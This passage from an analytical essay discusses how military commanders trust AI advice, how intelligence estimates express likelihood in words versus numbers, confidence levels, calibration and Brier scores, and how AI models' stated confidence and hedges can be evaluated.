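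A smaller Australian experiment did plant errors. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 officer cadets to act as a gunner protecting a patrol. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who came into view. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software adds to objects, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

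The cadets made many errors that correct labels could have prevented. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that they chose correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the stranger had a camera. They often shot people they should have spared, and accurate labels didn't measurably reduce how often they did so. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether.

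### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were more experienced than cadets, who have never commanded a brigade. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them.

Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment. In this method, people rate invented cases whose features vary at random, and the researcher estimates how much each feature changes the rating. The officers read about a large war against an equally strong adversary, in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The nine features were the type of platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians killed, the soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulations in force and which other country used the technology. The officers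 rated nine cases on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

The officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when the number of deaths was highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. The officers trusted the technology about equally whether an adversary or an ally also had it, so fear of losing an arms race doesn't seem to have swayed them. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the future.

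Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, and they count against the idea that officers defer to any machine. But the scenario describes battlefield technology used for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying messages. No officer had to decide whether to believe an AI's estimate that a neighbour was about to attack. The cases also stated how many civilians would die and how much the technology would help, which commanders don't know when they receive advice. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards to AI at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

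Officers' survey answers may also differ from what they do when a machine is wrong. The West Point study measured both attitudes and behaviour. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the matched public clearly agreed. The cadets also made fewer errors, but once the researchers controlled for group membership, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. A headquarters would therefore learn little about whether its officers over-trust a system by surveying their attitudes.

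### From target identification to strategic advice

Together, the studies make it unlikely that soldiers defer to machines by default when they face a single decision and can examine the evidence themselves. The evidence that soldiers are generally averse to AI advice is also weaker than it looks, because the clearest measure of aversion may include people whose own judgment was correct, and the Israeli result could reflect reasonable caution.

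Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of civilians partly by arguing that fairly low-ranking personnel identify aircraft, and that the public should do this about as well. The argument is reasonable for that task, but it gives no reason to expect generals to treat a forecast of war the same way. A cadet could check the AI's answer against the shape of a wing tip, but the commander on the border has no similar way to check an estimate of the neighbour's intentions.

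People may rely more on advice they can't check. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, which completely hid one of the identifying features or allowed less time. With AI advice, the difference was about 3.5 percentage points, twice the effect of describing the AI as well tested. The effect is small and the task was simple, but the result suggests that commanders could defer more on strategic questions than soldiers do on targets.

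Confidence could instead make people less willing to take AI advice. People who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The practice rounds gave them some basis for their confidence, but a general may be just as sure of a reading of foreign leaders without ever having had a comparable test. If aversion to AI advice also grows with the stakes, as the Israeli experiments suggest, senior commanders may reject strategic advice that would have improved their judgment.

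The consequences of rejecting advice also differ. A soldier who turns down an AI's proposed strike leaves things as they are, which is often the safer error. The commander facing a mobilisation has no such safe choice, because dismissing a sound warning may leave the border undefended. An AI might also recommend restraint, for example because the troop movements match last year's exercise. A commander who distrusts machines could ignore that advice as readily as advice to take military action. The Israeli experiments were about approving strikes, so they give little indication of how officers respond when an AI advises against using force.

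Over-trust may also take longer to develop than any of these experiments lasted. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and participants saw it for only ten rounds. Real systems may be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Workload could add to the problem, because an officer who examines one recommendation carefully in an experiment may not examine the fiftieth of the day as carefully. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty in a day.

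Organisations can also cause over-reliance that a test of individuals would miss. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so an officer who follows bad advice would only be obeying the rules. In a large headquarters, the commander often receives the machine's estimate through the staff. If an intelligence officer briefs the 70% without giving its source, the commander will take it for a colleague's judgment and may not apply the extra caution that the Israeli personnel showed towards a machine.

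## Should likelihood be stated in words or numbers?

An intelligence officer who briefs the commander on the system's 70% can repeat the figure or turn it into a word such as "likely". Intelligence services generally prefer words, and their analysts use estimative language, a short list of standard probability terms with official meanings. The services adopted these lists because ordinary words had misled readers, but readers often misunderstand the official terms too, unless the numbers appear beside them.

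### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board responsible for the estimate. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback because he had assumed the odds were much lower.

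Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The phrase had hidden their disagreement, so even a careful reader could not have worked out what they meant. Respondents to a CIA survey also disagreed about the phrase. The most common interpretation was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer.

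Ten years later, the word "fair" caused trouble in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, a failed attempt by CIA-backed exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, had given the plan a "fair chance" of success, which can mean a reasonably good chance or only a middling one. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes Peter Wyden's account of one officer involved, General Gray. In 1977, Gray was still "severely troubled" that he had not insisted on figures, and he considered the misreading of "fair" one of the key misunderstandings of the project.

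Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a table. They started with eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but decided the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started with the odds and had five levels: almost certain (about 93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

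Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected. One thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets themselves and would miss the intended meaning, and Kent admitted this was true. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

Kent's rule of writing "possible" when there is no good basis for odds would still be useful in the border case. If the neighbour's government has not decided whether to attack, there may be no such basis. An analyst could then write "possible" without a number, but a display with a box for a percentage will show one anyway.

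### Official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out seven bands of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a similar "probability yardstick". Defence Intelligence produced the first version of the yardstick in the early 2000s.

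| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: 55–75% |
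| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

The US bands share their edges, so a chance of exactly 80% can be "likely" or "very likely". The UK bands have gaps between them. Most hardly matter to an analyst who thinks in steps of five points, but there is no term for a chance of exactly 50%. The UK scale also uses "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban.

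NATO has a third scale, which *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) uses in an experiment. Its five terms are: highly unlikely (under 10%), unlikely (10–40%), even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) and highly likely (over 90%). An 85% chance of attack is "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the British scale and only "likely" on NATO's. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and an "even chance" on NATO's. Officers in an allied headquarters who copy a term from one nation's report into another's may change its official meaning without noticing.

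### How readers interpret the terms

A scale helps only if readers know it or look it up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each statement contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind, and the researchers compared the answers with the bands in Directive 203.

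| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| The word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. About half of the people with a link opened it, and those people opened it for two of the eight statements on average. A glossary at the back of a commander's brief would probably not help much.

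The overlap figures exaggerate the confusion somewhat. Someone who took "likely" to mean 65–70% would score only 20%, even though that range is well inside the official band of 55–80%. A re-analysis, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, removed this penalty. Agreement was then higher for every format, but the brackets kept their advantage.

Mandel and Irwin tested whether a likelihood word helps readers who already have a numerical range. They showed 1,202 North American adults NATO's likelihood scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Participants' best estimates fell inside the official range 40% of the time when the forecast used only a word, and 69% of the time when it gave a range, with or without the word.

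When participants saw only the word, their median interpretations of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. The forecast in the scenario was that half of the civilians would survive or die, and some participants may have repeated that proportion, which could explain part of the result. But the formats with numbers still did better after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

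Professional analysts interpret likelihood words more consistently than non-experts, but not consistently enough to make numbers unnecessary. One experiment in Irwin and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2022) included 41 intelligence analysts and asked for a best estimate and for upper and lower limits at separate points. About a quarter of the analysts gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely", compared with over half of the non-experts. The analysts were about evenly split in their preferred format, although most participants found numbers more informative.

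Better definitions of likelihood words can help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the meanings people already give these words, and readers understood them better than the official US and UK scales. But *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review by Dhami and Mandel, points out that agreement was still far from complete.

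Dhami and Mandel also describe an effect that defining the phrases does not remove. "A small probability" makes people think of the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening, even when they would assign the two phrases similar probabilities. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain". Other participants had given the two phrases the same probability.

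A staff officer could therefore push the commander in opposite directions by describing a 30% chance of attack as "some possibility" or as "doubtful". Kent warned that an analyst who calls an important 30% chance "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. When he explained the word to readers, he gave both odds, about three in four that the event will not happen and about one in four that it will.

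### Do numbers look more exact than the evidence?

The UK government says its analysts express likelihood in words so that readers do not think their judgments are more precise than they are, since most of those judgments do not rest on quantitative data. This risk is greater with AI, because a commander may assume that a machine calculated a likelihood of 70% from something measurable.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the objection on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel, and on a larger sample of the public. Participants read about proposed operations, with the chances stated in either words or percentages, and rated from one to seven their support for going ahead and for waiting to gather more information. In one version of a hostage rescue scenario, analysts judged it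 "likely" (65% in the numerical version) that the hostages were in a certain compound and, if they were, "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive.

Among 199 officials who read only this version of the rescue, those who saw percentages supported the raid less than those who saw words (4.52 on average, against 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11 against 3.14). If numbers created false confidence, the officials who saw percentages should have been keener to act. The other 208 officials read three scenarios, and numbers made no clear difference to their support overall. But among those who read the same version of the rescue, numbers reduced support by a similar amount.

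The officials may have been more cautious because numbers made them think harder about risk. Or the percentages may have made the raid sound worse than the words did. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35% for the risk of harming civilians, but Wintle's participants took the word to mean 29% on average in the intelligence statements, and 22% on its own. The researchers translated "likely" as 65%, but Wintle's participants took it to mean about 74%.

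Percentages also let the officials combine the two chances. The probability that the hostages were there and would come out alive was 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, little better than a coin toss. "Likely" and "very likely" sound more promising. Under Directive 203, a "likely" and a "very likely" chance could combine to anything from 44% (0.55 × 0.80), which counts as "unlikely", to 76% (0.80 × 0.95). Many plans depend on several things going right, so a commander who has only words cannot tell how risky the whole plan is.

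The experiment does not settle how commanders would treat a machine's figures. Both versions of the scenario warned participants that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, and a percentage on a screen may come without that warning. The researchers also did not measure anchoring, because they asked the officials for opinions on the raid and not for their own estimates of the chances. Wintle and colleagues tested for one kind of anchoring and found that people who had seen the official ranges later defined the words much as other people did. But that finding is about what "likely" means to people, and a commander's estimate of the chance of an attack could still move towards a figure of 70%.

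A number may well anchor a commander's judgment, but so can a word such as "likely". The word also makes anchoring harder to detect, because nobody knows what figure the commander took it to mean.

Numbers have a clearer drawback for the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked participants 35 questions about world affairs. Those who answered in percentages gave extreme answers more often than those who chose from seven standard terms. The officials were 14% less accurate with numbers on the main measure, and 6% to 17% less accurate on others. However, the more accurate half of the officials showed no clear difference between the formats.

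Training might reduce this problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2020) argues that training and practice can ease the drawbacks of numbers, whereas words are inherently vague.

Analysts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote a figure such as "1/10" beside each likelihood term. The analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might seem scientifically measured. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the figures and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

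### What rounding loses

Turning 70% into "likely" also discards information, even if every reader knows the official scale. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into coarser categories, the forecasts became less accurate.

The loss is easy to calculate for a single forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the report states r, the expected score is

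p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the second from stating the wrong probability. If the true chance is 79% and the reader takes "likely" as the middle of its band, 67.5%, the second term is 0.115², or about 0.013. That makes the expected score about 8% worse.

A small loss of accuracy can still change a decision. Suppose a commander considers the losses from an attack on an unprepared border ten times as bad as the burden of keeping a reserve brigade ready for a month. If readiness would prevent those losses, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 10%. In a US report, "very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20%, so the commander needs the underlying figure, such as 6% or 19%, to decide whether to keep the brigade ready.

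The more accurate the forecast, the more precision is worth keeping. If the system typically misses by 20 points, rounding its estimate to the middle of a 25-point band raises the typical error to about 21 points. If the band is then expressed as a word, and readers' interpretations have the 13-point spread that Wintle and colleagues found for "likely", the typical error rises to about 25 points. (Both figures assume independent errors.) For a weak forecaster, differences in how readers interpret the word therefore add much more error than rounding does.

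Decimals would add nothing useful to such a forecast. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can distinguish about nine to twelve levels of probability, which is more than the official scales offer but far fewer than a hundred. People also tend to think in round numbers. In the public quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half of the estimates were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five. A commander will probably understand that 70% is approximate, but 71.4% looks like a measurement. Rounding the system's figures to the nearest five percentage points would keep most of the useful detail without making them look measured.

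### One estimate in three wordings

The staff on the border could present the system's 70% as the word "likely" alone, as a point figure, or as "likely" with its official range. In this example, the commander would have put the chance of attack at 20% from the file alone, and moves halfway towards the system's estimate. The figures for the word alone cover one standard deviation either side of the average that Wintle and colleagues found for "likely".

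| Wording | Figure the commander may take from it | Commander's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "An attack is likely." | 60–86% | 40–53% |
| "The chance of an attack is 70%." | 70% | 45% |
| "An attack is likely (55–80%)." | 55–80% | 38–50% |

If a commander would send a brigade at any probability above 50%, the word "likely" alone could lead to either decision, depending on how the commander interprets it. A single percentage removes this source of variation. The commander may still move too far towards the system's estimate, but the staff will know which figure the commander saw and can later work out how much it affected the decision.

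The third wording is better than the bare word, but a commander could easily mistake its range for the system's estimate of the chance. The 55% to 80% in brackets only defines "likely", and would be the same if the system's figure were 57%. *On measuring agreement* suggests leaving out the word, so that the range can show the analyst's own uncertainty.

The best wording for the commander is therefore a rounded figure with the estimate's own range, such as "about 70%, with a range of 50% to 85%". The range is worth showing only if the staff can say how the system produced it and how accurate such ranges have been. The sentence should also state the chance that the event will not happen, as Kent did, such as "a 30% chance of no attack".

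A precise number is of little use if the event is vague. Directive 203 instructs analysts to make the timing and nature of an outcome clear as well as its likelihood. "A 70% chance that the mobilisation is a prelude to attack" could refer to an invasion this week or a raid next spring. If the estimate is instead "a 70% chance that ground forces cross the border within 30 days", the commander can plan for that event and the staff can check afterwards whether it happened.

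Headquarters that must use official terms can have the software add them to the figure automatically, according to one named scale. They should not leave the choice of word to a language model, because its training text uses "likely" in many different ways, and it may call the same 70% "likely" in one paragraph and "a serious possibility" in the next. The figure should also stay with the word when the report is passed on. If a US officer shortens "likely, about 70%" to "likely", an ally using NATO's scale could take it to mean as much as 90%.

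## Can an AI's statement of its own confidence be relied on?

A figure such as "about 70%" gives the commander the likelihood of an attack, but not the quality of the evidence behind it. Intelligence services express that separately with a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high. In machine learning, however, "confidence" usually means the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A display that reads "Attack: 70% confidence" is therefore probably showing a likelihood, but an intelligence officer could take it for a judgment about the sources.

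### Two estimates of 50%

Suppose the system on the border twice puts the chance of attack at 50%. The first time, reliable intercepts show that the neighbour's cabinet is evenly split and that one undecided minister will settle the matter next week. The second time, the system has counted tanks but has no information about the government's intentions, and it gives 50% only because an attack will either happen or not. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a similar pair of examples in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. A 50% chance that a candidate will win may come from a rigorous study of a tied race, or from an analyst who has not studied the race at all.

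A commander who had to act at once, and cared only about the expected results, would treat the two estimates alike. The difference matters if the commander can wait, because more satellite images would hardly change the first estimate, but one good intercept could move the second to 10% or 90%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how far new information could shift the estimate. In 2016 they tested whether these matter to 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue, with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. They randomly varied what the analysts in these scenarios reported about their evidence, their disagreements and the prospect of learning more. Each of the three affected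 at least two of the participants' four ratings, which covered support for acting, support for waiting, ethics and public defence.

| | Further work could change the estimate | Further work would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The table gives average support for gathering more information, on a scale from one to seven. Participants were much keener to wait if they could learn something by waiting when analysts agreed, but wanted to wait almost regardless when analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible rule, but on the border it could lead a commander to lose days to a disagreement that no new report would resolve.

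### Why agencies use confidence levels inconsistently

A National Intelligence University study that ODNI released in 2024 traces the confusion about confidence levels to the 2007 version of Directive 203, which required US analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. The agencies mostly agreed on three levels and gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many of these factors also affect the likelihood an analyst assigns to a judgment, so readers could not tell what the confidence level added. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

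In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, a senior official named Robert Cardillo told analysts to separate their confidence in a judgment from its likelihood. ODNI's current directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the university's study, the confusion between the two continued.

For example, the study calls it nonsensical to write that the invented country of Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. But Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush nearly that combination in 2007. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was a military facility, but Hayden reported low confidence because they could not find the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a reprocessing plant.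 Bush decided not to strike, partly because he could not justify a pre-emptive attack on that basis.

Both uses of "confidence" make sense. If it means trust in the probability, nobody should be almost certain because of a figure they distrust. If it means the amount of evidence about the particular case, a person can be nearly certain with little of it. For example, a doctor can be almost sure that a patient does not have a rare disease before running any tests, because so few people have it.

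A language model that has read reports from several agencies has no single definition to follow, so a "moderate confidence" in its output could mean any of these things. The staff can avoid the problem by giving the reason as well as the level:

> The chance that ground forces cross the border within 30 days is about 70%. Confidence in this estimate is low, because no source has reported on the government's intentions.

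### The bin Laden estimates

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of their answers. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, and some put it as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

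Morell said the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. His own experience included the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which had left him wary of circumstantial evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight than the others. The team leader who gave the highest estimate may have been too attached to the case, which is a reason to discount that one too. But to reach 50%, Obama had to give the low estimates much more weight than the rest. He may have been being cautious, or treating a complicated question as 50-50, as people often do. Friedman said in a 2014 WUSF interview that the clearest briefing would have given one weighted average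 and, separately, how much confidence people had in it.

Bin Laden was in the compound, but a single outcome cannot prove that 69% was a better estimate than 50%. Obama could also have had a good reason to lower all the advisers' estimates. If they all shared a mistaken assumption, as many analysts had about Iraq, averaging their estimates would not remove it. But that is a reason to doubt the evidence they shared, and the amount of disagreement between advisers is a poor measure of how reliable that evidence is.

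Averaging also goes wrong when advisers have seen different evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. They point out that both estimates would be higher if each analyst knew what the other did. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined chance is about 84%. A commander who gets 30% from an AI system and 40% from an intelligence officer could therefore be badly wrong to settle on a figure in between. The staff has to find out what evidence each adviser saw before it combines their figures.

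More controversially, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities doesn't help a commander who must decide now. If every value from 40% to 80% is equally plausible, in their view, the commander should act as if the chance were 60%. They would instead use the statement of confidence to show how much the estimate might change.

On the border, the staff might report that a reconnaissance flight tomorrow could raise the estimate from 70% to 85% or lower it to 40%. For these figures to be consistent, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall (⅔ × 85% + ⅓ × 40% = 70%). A commander who would send a brigade at any estimate above 50% has a reason to wait for the flight, provided a day's delay would do little harm. If the flight could only move the estimate to 65% or 75%, the result would not change the decision.

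### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. For example, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, so checking its calibration requires more than one forecast.

Suppose three systems each forecast whether ten convoys will cross a bridge by morning, and five of the convoys do. The last column shows each system's average Brier score over the ten forecasts, where lower is better.

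| System | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten convoys | 5 of 10 crossed | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five convoys, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five crossed, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| C | 99% for the same first five, 1% for the others | 4 of the first five crossed, 1 of the others | 0.20 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless because they do not distinguish one convoy from another. System B is also calibrated, and its forecasts do distinguish between convoys. System C distinguishes between them exactly as well as B but overstates its certainty, and its two bad misses account for nearly all of its score. Until the first miss, a commander would probably find C the most impressive of the three.

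Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only one alarm in a hundred precedes an attack, a system that gives a 1% chance every time will score about 0.01, close to a perfect 0, but it will never warn anyone. A useful test therefore compares the system with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen.

### How good are human intelligence forecasts?

Few intelligence organisations keep such scores. One exception is the Canadian unit whose analysts wrote numerical probabilities beside their likelihood terms. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of its forecasts from 2005 to 2011. In one forecast, the analysts gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

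The analysts did well. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who used the overall share of events that happened as the probability for every event would have scored 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from those that did not.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. The correction that best fitted the results turned a forecast of 75% into 90%, and one of 25% into 10%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A commander who lowered these analysts' 75% forecasts to 60% to be safe would have made them less accurate.

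Coders could not clearly score about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts by assigning them intermediate outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that drew on 3,622 forecasts, found no support for easy topics being the main reason for the good scores. Like the first study, it found good calibration with some underconfidence, in the 2,013 forecasts whose wording the researchers could translate into numbers.

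This record comes from one unit, and other experts have done worse. Mandel and Barnes contrast it with Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, who were overconfident. Forecasts by the best of them explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. A correction that suits underconfident analysts would make an overconfident system's figures less accurate, so a headquarters needs a record for each source before it adjusts that source's figures.

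### Do AI models know when they don't know?

The best-known current tests of AI models measure something narrower than the reliability of a model's stated confidence. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

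In autumn 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time, and the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

The calculation leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. Wrong guesses can still cancel out a lead in correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the benchmark's page, but Carbon had a better net score (54 against 46), which subtracts credit for wrong answers. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 24% of the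 answers Fable 5.1 attempted were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. For a staff officer looking up the range of a missile, Carbon might be the safer choice even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

The term "hallucination rate" also has no fixed meaning. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but soon changed the figure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. A brief that quotes a hallucination rate without naming the test and the denominator gives the commander almost no information.

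None of these figures can be compared with Mandel and Barnes's scores, because the analysts put probabilities on future events, while the models recalled facts or declined to. A model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question, but that would not make it well calibrated. A model that sensibly declines to name an obscure legal case may still give a groundless 70% probability of an attack, because a forecast has no stored answer that the model could fail to find. A fair comparison would score analysts and models on the same questions about future events, answered on the same day and with the same reports.

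### Do hedges help the reader?

Language models can also express doubt in words. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that helps. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

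A first-person hedge is plainly about the answer, but an impersonal one may sound like a remark about the subject, such as medicine. Military reports usually favour the impersonal style. A headquarters can keep that style, since software that writes "I" may encourage officers to treat it as a colleague, but the hedge should name what is in doubt. For example, "This estimate may be wrong because the system has no reports from inside the government" is clearer than "the situation remains uncertain".

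Wording can also lead people to trust an answer too much. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better.

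When the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording matched the models' internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the internal confidence contained useful information about the models' reliability that their usual prose did not convey. When a language model writes "70%", it generates the number as text, and it need not match any internal probability.

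This remedy is harder to apply to strategic advice. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, where a researcher can read the model's probability for each answer. A two-page assessment of a neighbour's intentions has no single internal probability, and a model may assign a high probability to a phrase only because the phrase is common. Internal probabilities need testing against outcomes just as much as the confidence a model states in writing.

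An AI's hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and hedges 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then right about 44% of the time and an unhedged one about 82%, so an officer knows which answers to check first. If the system hedges everything, the hedged answers are right 70% of the time, and the hedges don't help the officer decide which to check.

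A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is a blanket hedge of this kind. Officers who see it above every report have good reason to stop reading it, and they may then also miss a specific warning that matters. Or it could make them discount everything, including sound advice, as may have happened with the Australian cadets. Kim's and Steyvers's experiments were too short to show which response would prevail over months of daily use. A headquarters can check its own system by counting how often hedged and unhedged statements turn out to be wrong.

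### What should a system be tested on?

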